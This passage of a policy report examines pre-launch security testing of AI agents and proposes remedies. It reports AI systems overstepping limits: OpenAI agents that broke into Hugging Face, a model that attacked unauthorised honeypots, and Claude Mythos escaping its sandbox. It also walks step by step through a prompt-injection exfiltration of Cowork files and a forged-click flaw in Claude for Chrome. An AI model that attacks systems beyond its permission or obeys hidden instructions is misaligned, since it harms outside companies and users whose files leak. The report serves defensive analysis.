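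| ChatGPT memory | February 13, 2024, for selected users | May 22, 2024: false memories planted through content ChatGPT read | 99 days |
| Claude computer use | October 22, 2024 | October 24, 2024: a web page that got Claude to run malware | 2 days |
| ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent | October 21, 2025 | By October 23, 2025: several injections posted by users | 2 days or less |
| Claude Cowork | January 12, 2026 | January 14, 2026: theft of files | 2 days |

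Johann Rehberger published the first three attacks. The two long gaps are for features that OpenAI first released to small groups. His plugin attack appeared within days of OpenAI opening plugins to all paying subscribers, and his memory attack appeared about three weeks after OpenAI did the same with memory. This fits the earlier point that a small pilot attracts few serious attackers.

Two days before Anthropic announced its own browser pilot, Willison (2025) predicted that browser extensions of this kind couldn't be built safely. He still credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the risks.

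Five well-known products are too few to show how quickly attacks appear in general, and researchers pay most attention to products people are talking about. A quick attack also doesn't prove that the vendor's tests missed it. Anthropic warned about prompt injection when it launched computer use and again with Cowork, so it may have found similar attacks and decided to release the products anyway.

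A launch exposes a product to far more people than any testing team has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw takes 500 person-days to find on average. Twenty testers working for 20 days have about a 55% chance of finding it. If 2,000 curious people each spend one day on the product in its first week, they have about a 98% chance. The twenty testers would need 100 working days to match them.

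Whether testing finds an attack depends on who the testers are as well as how many there are. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes. Four of the five each came entirely from a single contestant. A vendor that hired 20 of the 464 contestants at random would have had about a 16% chance of getting at least one of those four people. Vendors can do better by hiring past winners, but the next inventive attacker may not have entered a competition yet.

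### How files left Claude Cowork

Cowork is an agent for office work that can read and edit folders on a user's computer. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can contact only a short list of internet addresses. One of these belonged to Anthropic's own service for developers, which accepts file uploads. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes how an attacker could use that service to steal a loan estimate:

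1. The user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents.
2. The user finds a file online that claims to teach Claude how to analyse property, and uploads it. The file contains hidden instructions in tiny white letters on a white background.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the help of the new file, so the hidden text enters the model's input.
4. The text tells Claude to send the largest available document to Anthropic's upload service, and supplies the attacker's access key.
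5. The virtual machine allows the connection, because the address is on its list. The document arrives in the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker can ask Claude questions about it.

The user never had to approve anything. The stolen document contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, for this demonstration. PromptArmor also stole customer records through the same route when the model was Opus 4.5, which is more robust.

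A test of the model alone could have shown that Claude sometimes follows hidden text, but not that the approved list still allowed data to be sent out. That part of the flaw was in ordinary software design, and Anthropic could have fixed it without making Claude better at resisting hidden text, for example by accepting uploads from the virtual machine only into the user's own account.

Anthropic also had a warning before it launched Cowork. According to PromptArmor, Rehberger had reported the same weakness in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged the report without fixing the problem. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025, about three months before the launch, but places the flaw in Claude Code.

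Cowork made the old flaw more serious. In a chat, an attacker can reach whatever the user has uploaded, which may be a single document, but a Cowork user may have connected a folder containing every client's records. Anthropic should have reassessed a report that looked minor for the first product before building another on the same foundation.

Anthropic called Cowork a research preview and told users not to give it access to sensitive files, while promoting it as a way to organise their desktops. It also asked them to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection", which Willison thought was unfair to ask of non-programmers. PromptArmor published an attack that used prompt injection to exfiltrate data from Cowork, and Willison (2026) described it the same day. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports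 that Anthropic then updated the virtual machine to restrict access to files.

A more robust model doesn't eliminate this kind of attack. PromptArmor reports in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that its attack on Microsoft's agent had a high success rate even when the agent used Claude Opus 4.7.

### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

The second case involved a software flaw rather than hostile text. In late April 2026, the security company LayerX published a flaw it called ClaudeBleed in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension (an add-on program that works inside the browser). Claude for Chrome accepted any instruction that came from Claude's website without checking which program had put it there, so another extension could give Claude orders.

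Anthropic responded in May by limiting such requests to nine tasks with fixed wording. This was an improvement, because another extension could no longer write Claude's instructions. Three of the tasks have Claude read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments.

A program could still start one of the nine tasks in Claude for Chrome by forging a click. The extension began a task when the user clicked a particular button, but it didn't check the browser's label for whether a click was real or generated by a program. Researchers at Manifold Security did this with six lines of code. By default, Claude then asked for the user's approval before reading anything, but it went ahead silently if the user had switched on "Act without asking".

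The Hacker News (2026) gives the sequence of events:

- On May 21, Manifold reported the flaw. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed.
- Before June 9, Anthropic marked that older report as resolved.
- On July 7, Manifold checked the newest version, eight releases later, and found the relevant code unchanged.
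- On July 14, there was still no patch, although Manifold said that one line of code would reject forged clicks.

The Hacker News unpacked the extension and confirmed that the flaw was still there. It couldn't tell whether "resolved" meant that a fix was coming or that Anthropic had judged the remaining risk acceptable. Accepting the risk would be easier to justify for users who kept the approval step, though Anthropic's own experiment showed that this step is weak protection.

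A better model wouldn't have helped. The forged click worked with Opus, Sonnet and Fable because each model received a task that Anthropic had written. An injection benchmark would have recorded no attack, and a probe that scans incoming documents would not have flagged the task. A person who reviews the code for a few hours is more likely to spot a missing check than an automated attacker with a million attempts at the model.

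GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the extension generally available in late August, with built-in defences against prompt injection. Such defences don't establish whether a person actually clicked, so buyers need separate evidence about the extension's code.

Other vendors have similar problems. In September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported that a single extension could take over AI features in five products and, in some demonstrations, reach files and sensors. In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described how an extension that controlled Claude's website could run code through Claude's desktop app, even on another computer signed into the same account. Anthropic was retiring Dispatch, the feature that allowed this, but Weizman warned that other Claude features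 let a website direct an agent on the user's computer in much the same way.

These failures occur where products connect. One team may test the model, another the extension and a third the desktop app, and each may get good results. But the attacker uses the extension to reach the app, and no single team's test covers that route.

### Finding attacks is cheap, but waiting is expensive

Gray Swan's competition paid $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or about $4.63 each. The true cost was higher because the prizes didn't cover building the scenarios, running the models or judging the results, and most contestants worked for little or nothing. That cost is still small for a company that trains frontier models. In the earlier invented example, each week of testing cost the vendor $1 million, so the prize pool equals the cost of less than seven hours of delay. If the vendor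 also lost $4 million of business a week to rivals, the prize pool would equal the cost of about 80 minutes.

But the competition took three weeks. A vendor that waited for the results, retrained its model and tested it again would lose much more from the delay than it spent on prizes. The vendor can do some of this work while it prepares other parts of the launch, but the model keeps changing during that time. The most useful test is therefore the one on the final version, when waiting costs the most.

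The steady successes in the competition suggest that more testing would probably keep finding attacks. In the Claude Opus 4.6 results that VentureBeat reported in its earlier comparison, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a screen with extended reasoning. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A vendor that stopped after a few attempts per scenario would have judged the model much safer.

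Outside testers can also find weaknesses that don't appear in a vendor's published tests. The company Promptfoo tested GPT-5.2 and found that jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at first but 78.5% in longer conversations. OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figure. None of this evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which a vendor released similar products after different amounts of testing, so it can't show how many real attacks an extra week of testing would prevent.

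Time pressure can make tests less reliable. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, pressed for time, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the systems that evaluated it. Anthropic saw no sign that the model had interfered, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could. An ordinary mistake, such as a test that records a successful attack as a failed one, seems more likely than interference.

Vendors will delay a release when they consider the danger severe enough. In a September post, OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against cyberattacks and unauthorised actions. It had concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. So a large company can hold back its flagship model even in a competitive market. An email assistant that leaks tax returns is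 much less alarming to its maker, though the clients whose returns it leaks may consider the harm serious.

### Who benefits from a finding

Attacks that work on one model often work on others, so one company's finding can protect everyone's customers. Suppose a set of attacks costs $300,000 to find, and knowing about it could save each of five vendors $100,000 in losses. The finding is worth $500,000 to the five together, but no vendor would pay for it alone. Each would rather wait for a rival to pay and then train on the results for free.

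Secrecy prevents that free-riding but wastes money on duplicate searches. If finding the attacks is worth $400,000 to each of the five vendors, each will pay $300,000 for its own search, and together they will spend $1.5 million on what one search could have found. Customers of a vendor that can't afford its own search don't benefit from the findings.

Gray Swan's sponsors partly solved the problem by supporting a single competition. But each vendor received only the attacks on its own models and on open ones, so none could learn from a rival's weaknesses.

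Publishing all the attacks would make them available to every vendor, including those that contributed nothing, but also to criminals. As a compromise, Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked on an open Qwen model and on no closed one, and offered to test other models on the full set without sharing it.

Vendors with good results have an extra reason to pay for testing, because they can advertise their scores. Anthropic, for example, does well on Gray Swan's benchmark and publishes other companies' results beside its own. A vendor with poor results has more reason to publish results from a test it designed itself, or to publish nothing. VentureBeat therefore advises buyers to treat a feature without a published rate as untested. This is harsh on a vendor that tested carefully but kept the results private, though it gives that vendor a reason to publish them.

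### Tests that reached real systems

Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that Hugging Face had no part in.

The way vendors measure hacking ability makes such accidents more likely. To learn what a model can do, testers give it hard targets and often switch off the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, the model was more dangerous to outsiders during its test than it would have been in the product.

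OpenAI then built a safer test of the same behaviour. It took the hardest ExploitGym problems and added two "honeypots", decoy targets in the surrounding test system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that two decoys are limited evidence about other situations, but the test revealed a serious tendency without involving another company.

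The accident also led OpenAI to pause some of its frontier training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring, and it didn't restart one large training run until August 28. Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion it had never agreed to. Testing caused this harm to an outside company, so a rule that made vendors pay only for harm caused by released products wouldn't cover it. If the vendor also had to pay for accidents during tests, it would have more reason to build a secure test environment before switching off a model's safeguards.

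Outside testers need secure environments too. During a partner's test of Claude Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. But a law requiring several organisations to test every powerful model would increase the number of places from which a model could escape.

Most tests of prompt injection are much less risky because they can use a simulated mailbox. If the agent forwards a fake tax return to a simulated attacker, nobody outside the test is affected.

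### Which remedies would have caught these flaws?

Policymakers and vendors have several ways to improve testing. This is how four of them might have worked against the problems described above.

| Remedy | Attacks that work on many models | Cowork's upload route | Forged clicks in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared attack data | Strong | Weak, unless it includes product flaws | Weak, unless it includes product flaws |
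| Mandatory outside tests | Depends on the attacker | Good, if testers get the whole product | Good, if testers inspect the extension |
| A release gate for each feature | Depends on the required score | Strong, if known flaws block a launch | Could have delayed general availability |
| Protection for independent researchers | Moderate | Strong, but after launch | Strong, but after launch |

Sharing attack data would be the easiest improvement to make for models, since much of what it requires is already in place. The British and American institutes already hold the competition's full set of attacks. They could run each new model against it and tell the vendor which types of attack succeeded, without revealing which rival's model each attack came from. Vendors would still have to prevent their models from merely memorising the set, so the institutes would need to withhold some attacks and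 add new ones.

Mandatory outside tests would deal with vendors that publish nothing. Anderson's history of the Common Criteria suggests that the vendor shouldn't choose the laboratory. The law would also have to define what the laboratory tests. A laboratory that received only the model would miss the approved address in Cowork and the unchecked click in Chrome. It would need the installed product, its default settings and some of its code. A laboratory that understands language models may also know little about browser extensions.

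Such tests also take time. A fixed two-week review would be a minor delay for a new model, but far too long for a patch that closes a leak. One solution is to require the full review only when a vendor adds a capability or connects two products, and to let vendors release fixes immediately. Vendors would then argue about what counts as a new capability, as they may already do under the EU's product liability rules.

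A release gate holds back a feature until it meets conditions set in advance. OpenAI's delay of Astra shows that a company can enforce a gate, though OpenAI both set the conditions and decided when Astra had met them. A useful condition for Cowork would have been that none of the parts it reused had an unresolved security report. Anthropic could have met that condition by changing how the upload service worked, without waiting for models that never follow instructions in hidden text.

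A release gate based on an attack success rate is harder to get right. Opus 5 would have passed a 1% limit for coding in July but failed it against September's stronger attacker. The limit should also depend on the feature. A 1% rate may be tolerable for an assistant that drafts replies for a person to send, but not for one that sends client files on its own.

Independent researchers found both product flaws. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July. Independent researchers cost vendors little and choose their own targets, so an official test could not easily replace them. However, a researcher who attacks a hosted product may break the terms of service, lose their account, or receive a letter from the vendor's lawyers.

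Vendors could promise not to sue or suspend researchers who use their own accounts and data and report what they find before publishing it. A legislature could make that promise binding. The protection would need limits, since an attacker caught stealing files might otherwise claim to be doing research. It should cover a researcher who tests an injection on a copy of a product, as Khan did with Cline, but not someone who sends the injection to strangers.

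Protecting researchers from lawsuits doesn't ensure that vendors answer their reports or fix the flaws. Khan got no reply from Cline. Manifold got a reply within a day, but the forged click still worked 54 days after its report. A researcher whose report goes unfixed can keep quiet, which leaves users exposed without their knowledge, or publish, which also alerts criminals. A deadline would make that choice easier. For example, the vendor could have 30 days to fix a reported flaw, switch off the affected feature, or explain publicly why it accepts the risk. For Claude for Chrome, the vendor would have had to do one of these by June 20, more than two months before the extension left beta.
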